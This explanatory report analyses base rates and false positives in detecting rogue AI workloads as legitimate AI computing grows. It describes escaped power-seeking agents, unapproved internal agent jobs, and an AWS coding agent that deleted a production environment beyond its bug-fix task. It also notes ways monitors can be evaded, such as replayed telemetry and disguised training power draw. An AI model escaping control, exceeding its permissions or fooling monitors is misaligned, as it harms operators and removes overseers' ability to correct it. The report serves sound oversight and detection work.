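# Base rates and false positives in detecting rogue AI workloads as legitimate AI computing grows

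## Rogue workloads, monitoring and the terms of the problem

A rogue AI workload is computation that an AI system runs, or that someone runs on its behalf, without approval from the people entitled to give it. It may run on machines that the system obtained by itself, or in an account that a company opened for another purpose. Sanctioned workloads have that approval. Both kinds consist of training and inference. In training, a model learns from data by repeatedly adjusting the numbers (the weights) that determine its behaviour. Inference is the use of a model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Rogue and sanctioned workloads also use the same chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for computer graphics and which suit any work that splits into many parallel calculations.

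These definitions follow the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The same glossary defines a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A rogue workload can be much less serious. For example, an unapproved job that an engineer notices after an hour and stops is a rogue workload, but it involves no permanent loss of control. The purpose of monitoring is to find such jobs while someone can still stop them.

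However, approval depends on people and their records, and no sensor measures it. Every detector therefore looks for signs that tend to accompany a lack of approval, such as a training run at a site whose operator declared none, or a connection to a server that nobody recognises. How well these signs indicate a lack of approval depends a good deal on how the workload became rogue.

### Three situations and a related one

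In the first situation, a copy of a model runs on machines its developer doesn't control. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, describe this as the case of a "power-seeking agent", an AI system that leaves the environment it started in and acquires resources on its own. They drew on 14 interviews with practitioners in AI security, open-source investigation and neighbouring fields. In June 2026 they judged that no current system had fully demonstrated the abilities this requires, though they thought the gap was narrowing quickly.

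A rogue workload can also be an unapproved job inside the developer's own cluster. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a "rogue deployment" in its *Progress Report* (2026) as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists permissions that AI systems inside a company can receive but outside customers never get, including write access to experimental code and the ability to launch training runs. An agent with those permissions can submit a job the same way researchers do, without having to break in.

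Finally, the computing may be fully approved while the agent's actions are not. Bollinger and colleagues call this "institutional compromise": an organisation legitimately deploys an agent, and the agent pursues its task beyond the limits the organisation intended. They treat it as the more urgent case because today's AI systems already have the abilities it requires. Their example is an Amazon Web Services coding agent that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025 and deleted and rebuilt a production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. The account, the chips and the job were all approved. Only the part of the computation that served the unapproved action counts as rogue, and it is mixed in with the rest. Someone monitoring only the hardware would probably have seen just the agent activity they expected.

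Most detection experiments concern a fourth case, in which a human operator secretly trains a model. The interest comes from the many proposals for governing AI that would require developers to register or limit large training runs. A United States executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report any run above 10^26 arithmetic operations. Enforcing such rules requires a way to find unreported runs. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, distinguish two parties who might hide a run: a cloud tenant who rents GPUs and disguises the work from the provider, and a hardware operator who owns the machines and disguises it from a regulator.

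Hidden training is a fair stand-in for a training run that an internal agent launches without permission, since the chips do the same work whoever gave the order. It represents an escaped copy less well, because a copy that merely keeps itself running performs inference, which a training detector isn't designed to flag. The experiments also test how well humans conceal training, and an AI system may be better or worse at this.

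### Who can watch, and what they see

The developer has the best view of its own cluster. It holds the internal logs of what its models did, which Bollinger and colleagues count among the most diagnostic traces, and it can compare each running job with the jobs its staff approved. It is less clear whether anyone outside can require it to make that comparison. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds gaps in all four regulatory frameworks it covers. One gap is uncertainty about whether purely internal use of a model triggers any obligations.

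A cloud provider controls the host machine's operating system and the layer that divides the machine among customers, while the customers control the programs they run. The provider can therefore collect telemetry, meaning routine measurements of a machine that leave out the content of the work. Rahman and Tajdari use nine such readings, taken once a second from a library that NVIDIA supplies with its GPUs: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the volume of data entering and leaving the chip. None of these contains code, model weights or training data, which matters to customers who would refuse a closer inspection.

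Readings this crude can still separate kinds of work because training uses more energy than inference. A model produces an output with one forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. An operator can spread that energy use over a longer period or train less, but a given amount of training still requires it.

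Providers also see bills and network traffic. The practitioners interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues had the most confidence in traffic to companies that sell inference as a lead, because an agent that depends on a leading model must send its requests to one of a small number of cloud providers. Such an agent can't easily avoid producing this traffic, but the traffic isn't suspicious in itself because every paying customer of those companies produces it too. An agent that runs entirely on local machines produces none.

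An outside inspector, such as a regulator or the other party to an international agreement, is in a weaker position because the operator may be the one hiding a workload. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, review the channels open to an inspector. Chips could log their own activity, taps could record the data that passes between chips, and staff could give interviews or blow the whistle. Each of these requires trusting either hardware that the operator controls or the operator's employees. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out that telemetry has the same weakness, since an operator could report fabricated readings or replay those of an authorised job while a hidden one runs. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results hold against a hardware operator only if the chips and the monitoring software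 resist tampering and the readings travel over an authenticated channel.

A power meter on an input cable avoids the difficulty because the inspector can install it and secure it against tampering by the operator, but its readings are less detailed. Researchers in a laboratory can clamp a 10 MHz probe around the supply cables of a single GPU. According to Kimpson and colleagues, an inspector would realistically get about ten readings a second, each giving the combined power of the many machines in a rack or a whole facility.

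People without special access can also search for rogue workloads. Bollinger and colleagues argue for such searches and suggest looking in publicly shared chatbot transcripts, internet address records and company procurement documents, among other places. But they rate the feasibility of spotting a system that replicates itself across infrastructure as low for outsiders and high for anyone with regulatory access, and they present open sources as a complement to other monitoring. Their ratings rest on expert judgement, and they had no confirmed incident to check it against.

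Who is best placed to detect a rogue workload depends on the situation. When a copy of a model escapes, its developer may lose sight of it just as a cloud provider gains what looks like an ordinary new customer. An unapproved job in a developer's cluster is obvious to anyone who can read the list of approved jobs, but it may add little to the total power measured at the facility's meter. An approved agent that oversteps leaves evidence in its actions and outputs. For this case, the practitioners pointed to two signs: work far more thorough than the task required and sophistication out of proportion to the goal.

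### Four numbers that describe a detector

Suppose a cloud provider checks 1,000 jobs, of which 50 are rogue. That is far more than any provider should expect, but it keeps the figures easy to follow. Its detector flags 59 jobs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue jobs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sanctioned jobs | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all jobs that are rogue (50 in 1,000, or 5%). Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of rogue jobs that the detector flags (40 in 50, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of sanctioned jobs that it flags (19 in 950, or 2%). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct (40 in 59, or about 68%).

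In the table, the false-positive rate is 2%, but nearly a third of the alarms are false. People often confuse these two figures. Both count the same 19 jobs, but the first divides them by the 950 sanctioned jobs and the second by the 59 alarms. An investigator responding to an alarm needs to know the precision, which depends on the base rate as well as the detector and can be calculated exactly with Bayes' theorem.

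For this reason, a precision figure from a laboratory does not carry over to a data centre. Rahman and Tajdari report 97.4% precision for their classifier, a program they fitted to labelled examples of different kinds of work. Training runs made up 867 of the 1,404 runs they recorded, or about 62%. Anyone monitoring a real facility for hidden training would expect it to make up a much smaller share of jobs.

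Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on the base rate in this way, but they can change with a detector's settings. Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off that triggers an alarm. A lower cut-off catches more rogue work but also flags more sanctioned work. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to set it low and accept the false alarms, and a cloud provider to set it high to avoid bothering legitimate customers. The same software would then have a higher false-positive rate for the regulator than for the cloud provider.

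A false-positive rate also depends on which legitimate work was used to measure it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which checks GPUs against work the operator has declared in advance, sets its cut-off so that only a small chosen share of a sample of declared work exceeds it. The false-positive rate on that sample is therefore close to the chosen share, but it may differ for kinds of legitimate work that the sample left out.

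### The unit of judgement

The table counted jobs, but a detector could just as well judge a few seconds of one GPU's activity, a customer's account or a whole building. The thing it judges is called the unit of judgement. A false-positive rate has no practical meaning unless we also know the unit and how many judgements the detector will make.

Rahman and Tajdari divide their telemetry into 30-second windows, with a new window starting every 15 seconds. A monitor running continuously at that pace would judge each GPU 5,760 times a day. With a false-positive rate of 1% per window, a GPU running only legitimate work would set off about 58 alarms a day. With a false-positive rate of 1% per job, a hundred legitimate jobs would produce one alarm, however long they ran. A summary could describe both detectors as having "a 1% false-positive rate".

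If a monitor judges a legitimate unit *n* times, with a false-positive rate of *f* each time, the expected number of false alarms is *n* × *f*. If the verdicts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

In the power-meter study, the detector's error rates depend heavily on whether they are measured per observation or per day. Kimpson and colleagues test it on simulated power readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute observation. If every flagged observation raised an alarm, an innocent facility would produce almost three false alarms over the 288 observations in a day, and by the formula about 94% of its days would include at least one. But the researchers also judge each day as a whole, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or one innocent day in a thousand. The most effective disguise they found hides training in up to 73% of five-minute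 observations, but over a full day the detector still catches at least 87% of the runs that use it.

The formula optimistically assumes that successive windows are independent, but windows from the same job resemble each other. Kimpson and colleagues note that their method responds to a regular rhythm in the power draw, so other loads with a similar rhythm also trigger it. A harmless job with such a rhythm would trigger it repeatedly. False alarms would then fall on fewer sites than the formula predicts, and observing those sites for longer would not clear them.

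The base rate depends on the unit counted. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs in a day on 20,000 GPUs, and one of those jobs is rogue and occupies eight GPUs for 15 minutes. The base rate is 1 in 1,000 by jobs, 1 in 2,500 by GPUs, and 1 in 240,000 by five-minute windows of GPU activity (24 of 5.76 million). A detector that judges windows therefore has a much rarer target than one that judges jobs.

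All of this would matter less if AI computing were unusual. Researchers showed some years ago that they could tell machine learning from other heavy computing when nobody tried to disguise it. Detecting machine learning would alone justify a visit to a site with no reason to run AI, but not to one that trains and serves models all day, and sites of the second kind are multiplying. If nearly every data centre runs AI, an investigator will learn little from an alarm that only detects its presence.

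## Why most alarms about rare events are false

If 100 GPUs in a fleet of 100,000 are running rogue workloads, a detector that checks each GPU once, with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, will flag 99 of them. It will also flag 1% of the 99,900 legitimate GPUs, which adds 999 false alarms. Only about 9% of the 1,098 alarms will be correct.

By most standards this is a good detector, since it correctly classifies 99% of rogue GPUs and 99% of legitimate ones. It still produces about ten false alarms for every true one, because there are 999 legitimate GPUs for every rogue one and it wrongly flags 1% of them.

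### Bayes' theorem in two forms

Write *b* for the base rate, *R* for recall and *F* for the false-positive rate. Rogue units that set off an alarm make up a share *bR* of the whole fleet, and legitimate units that set one off make up (1 − *b*)*F*. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. For the fleet it gives 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999), or 9%.

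A second form uses odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A base rate of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to odds of 1 to 999. Dividing *bR* by (1 − *b*)*F* gives:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × *R*/*F*

*R*/*F* is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable an alarm is for a rogue unit than for a legitimate one. Here it is 0.99/0.01, or 99. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds that a unit is rogue by 99, from 1:999 to about 1:10.

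By the odds form, the likelihood ratio must reach 999 for half of all alarms to be correct. With recall at 99%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. For 90% of alarms to be correct, it would have to fall to about 0.011%. Better recall hardly helps, because it can't exceed 100%. A detector that caught every rogue GPU would add one true alarm to the 99 and raise precision to only 9.1%.

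The detector is still informative. Only one of the 98,902 GPUs it doesn't flag is rogue. A team that checks only the flagged GPUs inspects 1,098 instead of 100,000 and finds 99 of the 100 rogue ones.

### Axelsson's argument

Computer security faced this problem long before rogue AI was a concern. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to programs that search a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users, and one security officer, who probably has other duties too, to deal with the alarms. The site produces about a million audit records (log entries) a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 in a million records belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 1 in 50,000.

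Axelsson counted ten records as one event, so the site has 100,000 events a day. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would therefore raise about one false alarm a day. Its precision would be 66% with perfect recall and 58% with a recall of 70%, which Axelsson considered more realistic. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, for a precision of 2%. The detector from the GPU fleet would do even worse at this site, where about one in 500 of its alarms would be correct.

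Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, more than the ability to recognise intrusions, limits what an intrusion detector can do. In his figures, cutting recall from 100% to 70% lowers precision by eight percentage points, while raising the false-positive rate a hundredfold lowers it from 66% to 2%. He saw no reason for the situation to improve, since faster computers would produce more audit records and intrusions probably wouldn't increase at the same rate.

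A longer version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Where a test gave a range of results, Axelsson used the most favourable one. The best entrant in an evaluation sponsored by DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, came close to the requirement, as did two methods that analysed the requests programs make to the operating system. Several other detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be correct. This weaker group included all his results for anomaly detection, which flags whatever departs from a record of normal activity.

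Even the good results may overstate how well the detectors work. In the DARPA evaluation, the attacks differed between the training data and the final test, and recall fell sharply on the unfamiliar ones. False alarms did not rise, but Axelsson suspected that this was because the ordinary traffic had stayed the same, so the detectors were never tested on unfamiliar legitimate activity.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 describes his imaginary site, and he acknowledged that the probabilities behind it were subjective. The figure also depends on his choice of ten records as the unit of judgement. Someone who impersonates a user for weeks would leave traces in far more records, which would make the base rate higher. But his conclusion about the false-alarm rate would hold at any site where intrusions are rare.

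### The fallacy and the arithmetic

Axelsson illustrates the base-rate fallacy with a medical test. The test is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, but most people guess a much higher figure.

The base rate fallacy is an error of judgement. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) defines it as a cognitive bias, a tendency to give the base rate too little weight. Other papers use the name for the false alarms themselves. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can foresee another model's misbehaviour, says the fallacy "arises" when malicious events are so rare that a good detector produces many false alarms.

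The two problems have different remedies. Teaching an investigator Bayes' theorem corrects the mistaken guess but does not reduce the number of false alarms. An investigator who knows that the fleet's alarms have a precision of 9% still faces 999 false ones. Reducing that number takes a better detector or a different set of units to judge.

Published test results make the mistake easy to commit. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal behaviour in AI agents. In the test sets that included both normal and abnormal samples, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total. None of the evaluations varied that share to test the detectors when attacks were rare.

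The researchers then did so themselves, with agents that an attacker had hijacked by planting instructions in the material they read. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen legitimate case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 2% of sessions were attacks, this detector's precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. At 0.1%, the base rate of the GPU fleet, its precision fell to 0.4%.

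Another of their detectors caught fewer attacks (68% against 77%) but flagged 4.5% of legitimate sessions instead of 19%. Its likelihood ratio was therefore about 15 instead of 4, and its precision at the 2% attack rate was 24%. Precision also depended heavily on which legitimate sessions were used. At the same attack rate, the first detector's precision was 11.7% when all the legitimate sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were hard to tell apart from attacks. The sessions were synthetic and the detectors fairly simple, so more sophisticated monitors may well perform better, though a high AUROC alone would not show whether they do.

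Researchers who do report precision still have to assume a base rate, and the result can depend heavily on it. *StepShield* (2026) tests detectors of rogue agents, the best of which has 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate. The paper reports 60% precision for this detector, assuming a rogue rate of 8.1%, which it calls realistic. At the GPU fleet's rate of 0.1%, the same detector would have about 1.7% precision. *PreAct-Bench* assumes a rate close to *StepShield*'s, 8%, based on the share of malicious requests among users' queries, and notes that this is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. Nobody has measured the rate for rogue workloads, so precision is best reported at several base rates.

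### When a false alarm is worth its cost

A detector with low precision can still be useful, just as people evacuate buildings for fire alarms that are usually false. Whether its precision is acceptable depends on the burden of a needless check compared with the harm from a miss.

Suppose ignoring a rogue unit is *C* times as harmful as making a needless check. If an alarm has precision *P*, investigating it leads to 1 − *P* needless checks on average, and ignoring it does as much harm as *P* × *C* needless checks. Investigating is therefore better whenever *P* is greater than 1/(1 + *C*). For the GPU fleet, where precision is 9%, this holds if missing a rogue GPU is more than about ten times as harmful as a needless check. If it is 500 times as harmful, ignoring all 1,098 alarms would do as much harm as 49,500 needless checks, while investigating them all would lead to 999.

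The same reasoning sets the detector's cut-off. Someone who investigates every alarm and nothing else has an expected cost per unit of (1 − *b*)*F* + *Cb*(1 − *R*), where the first term is needless checks and the second is misses. Lowering the cut-off raises the false-positive rate by some amount Δ*F* and recall by Δ*R*. It saves money as long as

Δ*R*/Δ*F* > (1 − *b*)/(*bC*)

With the fleet's base rate and *C* at 500, the right-hand side is about 2. The operator should therefore keep lowering the cut-off as long as each step is at least twice as likely to flag a given rogue GPU as a given legitimate one. If rogue GPUs were ten times rarer and *C* stayed at 500, the right-hand side would be about 20 and the best cut-off would be stricter.

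Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, developed this method partly in response to Axelsson. They argue against judging a detector by its false-alarm rate alone, or by the area under its curve of recall against false alarms (the AUROC). Their example uses traffic from a DARPA evaluation, with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions, and assumes that a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. The detector has five settings. The strictest catches 60% of intrusions with a false-positive rate of 2 in 100,000, and the loosest catches 72% at 15 in 100,000. These figures imply a precision of about 66% at the strictest setting and 24% at the loosest. Yet the loosest setting has the lowest expected cost of the five, about 30% below that of the strictest.

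They also find that the detector is no use when intrusions are rare enough or common enough. In their example, the cheapest policy is to ignore every alarm if fewer than about 1 in 15 million sessions are intrusions, and to treat every session as an intrusion if more than about 1 in 140 are.

This qualifies Axelsson's argument. At his hypothetical site, a precision of 2% would justify checking every alarm if a missed intrusion cost more than about 50 needless checks. But Axelsson believed that a security officer faced with so many false alarms would soon ignore them all. Ulvila and Gaffney's method doesn't account for this, because it assumes that each check costs the same and works equally well however many came before it.

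The method also needs a value for *C*, which Bayes' theorem can't supply, and nobody has a good one for rogue AI. Someone who thinks an escaped model could do irreversible harm might put *C* above 99,000. The formula would then call for inspecting all 100,000 GPUs, with or without an alarm. Someone who expects the typical rogue workload to be a misconfigured job might put *C* below ten and ignore the detector.

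The harm from a needless response is easier to agree on, and it depends on the response. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defences against faked voices and video, points out that more false alarms may be justified when the response is a callback before a large bank transfer than when it is blocking routine calls. The same applies to a data centre. Suppose missing a rogue job is as bad as 500 needless checks of the logs, and wrongly shutting down a customer's training run is as bad as 100. An alarm with 9% precision then justifies reading the logs, which requires only 0.2%, but not a shutdown, which requires about 17%. *Evaluating Deception* also suggests running checks only at high-value decision points, where attacks are more common, because a higher base rate improves precision without any change to the detector.

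### Adding a second detector

One way to reduce the 999 false alarms is to run a second detector on the flagged GPUs. Suppose it also has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and that its errors are independent of the first detector's, so that legitimate GPUs flagged by the first are no more likely than other legitimate GPUs to set off the second. The likelihood ratios then multiply. The odds that a GPU flagged by both detectors is rogue become 99 × 99 to 999, or almost 10 to 1, and precision rises from 9% to 91%.

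However, two detectors often make the same mistakes. A legitimate job whose power draw has an unusual rhythm could trigger both a power meter and a classifier that reads power from the chip. The table shows what happens to the fleet's 1,098 alarms if the second detector catches 99% of the rogue GPUs among them but shares some of the first detector's false alarms.

| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats | True alarms left | False alarms left | Precision |
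|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| 10% | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| 50% | 98 | 500 | 16% |
| 100% | 98 | 999 | 9% |

If the second detector repeats half of the first detector's false alarms, its likelihood ratio on the flagged GPUs is about 2, although testing it alone would still give 99. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues found the same problem in medicine (*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, 2024). Researchers often have results only for each test separately, and the simplest way to combine them is to assume the tests are independent, which the review calls a strong assumption.

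Running the same detector again is the weakest version of this idea. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* (Balayla, 2022) derives the number of positive results needed to reach a given precision, which is log(target odds / starting odds) / log(likelihood ratio), rounded up. For the GPU fleet, two positive results bring precision above 50% and three bring it above 99%. The formula assumes that the results are independent, but Balayla warns that repeating a test under the same conditions may not give independent results, and recommends a different test where one exists. In a data centre, checking the flagged job against the list of approved jobs would probably work better than measuring its power again, because the list and the power reading are less likely to be wrong for the same reasons.

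So far an alarm has counted only if both detectors agree. An operator could also respond when either one flags a GPU. If their errors are independent, this raises recall in the fleet to 99.99% but nearly doubles the false-positive rate, so precision drops to about 5%. In practice, a combination can produce far more false positives than a single detector. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested a system that merges several detectors of AI-generated images, and the merged system's false-positive rate was 9.4 times that of one of its components. If 1% of images were synthetic, the merged system's precision would be 13%, against 57% for the single detector.

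Yet responding to either alarm can still be the right policy. In Ulvila and Gaffney's example, adding a second, independent copy of the detector and responding to either one lowers precision from 24% to about 17%, but it cuts the expected cost by more than two-thirds. Misses are so costly in this example that catching more intrusions outweighs the additional false alarms.

Dependence is most harmful when a system adds up many weak signs. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) considers a system that monitors 1,000 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator, and about a 3 in 10^35 chance of matching 15 chosen in advance. But the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000, and an innocent person matches five on average. The chance of reaching 15 is therefore about 0.023%, which means about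 226 false alarms in a city of a million innocent people.

That rate would be acceptable for the GPU fleet, where it would mean only about 23 false alarms. Pollanen analyses a population with no guilty people in it, so we can't calculate precision from his figure alone. His assumption that the indicators are independent is a bigger worry. Suppose they come in 200 groups of five, and the five in each group always match together. Matching three groups by chance is then enough to reach 15, and the chance of a false alarm rises to about 8%, or 80,000 people in the same city. A system that scores accounts on dozens of overlapping signs of rogue activity could fail in this way even if each sign were rare.

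### Waiting for more alarms

A monitoring team can also let evidence build up before it acts. Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008) studied this option in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*. They start from the problem that, when base rates are low, a company wastes money on false alarms if it acts on every signal but gets nothing from its detector if it ignores them. Their waiting-time policies specify how long to wait after a signal before acting.

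The researchers calculated the optimal waiting time with stochastic dynamic programming, a method for choosing successive actions when later events are uncertain. Because the optimal policy is difficult to apply in many situations, they also derived a simpler "myopic" policy based only on immediate costs. In simulations, it behaved much like the optimal policy and did better than some commonly used rules, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of alarms. These simulations don't show how the policy would perform with real investigators and intruders.

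The odds form shows why waiting for more results can help. Suppose a weaker detector, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, checks each GPU in the fleet once a day. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a rogue workload by 16, and each day without an alarm multiplies them by about 0.2. After one alarm, the odds are still about 60 to 1 against a rogue workload. After three in a row, they are 4 to 1 in favour if the daily results are independent. They would not be independent for a legitimate job that looks suspicious all week.

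Waiting also gives a real rogue workload more time to run. A three-day delay may be acceptable for a training run that lasts weeks. It would be useless against a job that finishes in 15 minutes, and dangerous if an escaped copy of a model could use those days to spread to other machines. The necessary delay depends on the base rate. If the fleet had ten times as many legitimate GPUs and still only 100 rogue ones, the odds after three alarms in a row would still be about 5 to 2 against the workload being rogue, and the team would need a fourth alarm.

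## What growth in legitimate AI computing does to the calculation

How quickly a fleet's base rate changes depends on how quickly legitimate AI computing grows. Chip counts, computing capacity and electricity use have grown at very different rates, and only some of that growth adds false alarms.

### How fast AI computing is growing

Most of the figures for chips come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. Its *AI Chip Sales* database measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after the NVIDIA GPU that was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A newer chip that can perform 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The latest figure for capacity growth, from November 2026, comes from Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview.

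The usual source for electricity figures is the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* compares growth in data centres' demand with a 3% rise in total electricity demand. The trade publication Enlit World reports the IEA's separate figure for data centres that focus on AI.

| Quantity | Period | Growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
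| AI chips sold to date | Year to September 2025 | 2.1 times (9.2 to 19.3 million) | Sums of quarterly estimates by Epoch AI |
| Capacity of those chips, in H100-equivalents | Year to September 2025 | 3.3 times (5.0 to 16.5 million) | Sums of quarterly estimates by Epoch AI |
| Computing capacity | One year, published November 2026 | 2.6 times | Epoch AI |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres | 2025 | 1.5 times | Enlit World |
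| Electricity used by all data centres | 2025 | 1.17 times | IEA |

Capacity has grown faster than the number of chips because each new chip does more. In the third quarter of 2025, designers sold about 2.7 million AI chips, 20% more than a year earlier, with nearly three times the total capacity. The gap was smaller for Google's TPUs in 2026. Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter than in the second, with twice the total capacity.

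Growth in AI computing capacity has slowed since 2023. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly six times in 2023, when sales surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. An older estimate of 3.3 times a year covers the whole period since 2022, including the surge. In projections, tenfold growth takes about two years at the older rate and two and a half at the newer one.

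These figures are all imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% intervals typically span a factor of two, and its counts include chips that are ready to install, whether or not they are running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these would have been operating if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six.

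### Capacity and the number of units

The expected number of false alarms is the false-positive rate multiplied by the number of legitimate units the detector judges. Computing capacity doesn't appear in that calculation. Epoch AI estimates that one NVIDIA B200 GPU is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. If an operator replaced 100,000 H100s with 100,000 B200s, its capacity would be about 2.5 times as large, but the reference detector would still produce 999 false alarms if its false-positive rate stayed the same. The rate might change, because a detector fitted to one chip's power draw may need refitting for another.

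The number of jobs could grow more slowly than the number of chips or much faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that leading AI supercomputers have more than 100,000 chips, so a single training run could occupy every GPU in a fleet as large as the reference fleet. A detector that classified jobs would then make only one classification. AI agents could instead increase the number of jobs, because they can start many small ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That rate can't last long, and it measures spending rather than jobs, but it suggests that a developer's job count could grow faster than its chip count for a while.

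The number of customer accounts can diverge even more from the number of chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has a capacity of about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A detector that classifies customer accounts might have only one to classify there.

For a detector that judges GPUs, the chip count is therefore a better guide to the growth in false alarms than a headline such as "AI computing grew 2.6 times." False alarms did not necessarily grow by the same factor.

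### Ten times as many legitimate GPUs

Suppose the reference fleet grows from 100,000 GPUs to 1,000,000 while the number of rogue GPUs stays at 100. The detector still flags 99 of them, but it now also flags 1% of the 999,900 legitimate GPUs, or 9,999. Precision falls from 9% to about 1%, or from one rogue GPU in every 11 alarms to one in every 102.

If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.1 times a year, it would grow tenfold in about three years. A single company's fleet can grow faster. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI's computing capacity rises from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, more than a ninefold increase in power. The number of chips probably grew somewhat less, since a B200 draws up to 1,200 watts and the older H100 up to 700.

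To bring precision back to 9%, the detector would have to produce only 999 false alarms from the larger fleet. Its false-positive rate would therefore have to fall from 1% to 0.1%, by the same factor as the base rate. More generally, suppose legitimate units grow by a factor of *g* each year, rogue units grow by a factor of *r*, and recall does not change. To keep precision constant for *t* years, the false-positive rate must become

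*F* × (*r*/*g*)^*t*

where *F* is the rate at the start. With *r* at 1 and *g* at 2.1, it must fall by a little more than half every year. A one-off improvement in the detector, even a large one, buys only a few years. Reducing the false-positive rate tenfold would offset about three years of growth at this pace.

The total number of false alarms may matter less to a company that can afford to hire more investigators. If its monitoring team also grows tenfold, each investigator handles about as many alarms as before but finds only a tenth as many rogue GPUs. Monitoring costs the same per legitimate GPU, but about ten times as much per rogue GPU found.

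Whether the extra checks are worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed rogue GPU would do. If one miss is as bad as 500 needless checks, the operator should still investigate every alarm in the larger fleet, because doing so prevents harm equivalent to 49,500 needless checks and requires only 9,999. At about fifty times the original fleet size, the needless checks would be as bad as the harm prevented, so the operator would need a better detector or a stricter cut-off before the fleet grew that large.

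### When running AI stops being a clue

Growth can also weaken a sign that once distinguished rogue machines from legitimate ones. Every rogue machine in these examples runs AI, so an inspector might first check which machines run AI. If 5% of legitimate machines do, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.05, or 20. If 90% do, it is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so finding that a machine runs AI barely changes the odds that it is rogue.

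In a group of 100,000 machines with 100 rogue ones, the sign narrows the search to 5,095 machines in the 5% case. About 2% of those are rogue, compared with 0.1% of the whole group. In the 90% case, the inspector still has 90,010 machines to consider, and 0.11% of them are rogue.

The same change can raise an existing detector's false-positive rate. For example, a detector might flag 1.1% of legitimate AI machines, 99% of rogue machines, and no machines doing ordinary computing. When 5% of the legitimate machines run AI, it produces about 55 false alarms and its precision is 64%. When 90% run AI, the same detector on the same number of machines produces about 989 false alarms and its precision is 9%. A vendor who measured the false-positive rate across all legitimate machines in the first case would have found 0.055%, far below the 0.99% rate in the second.

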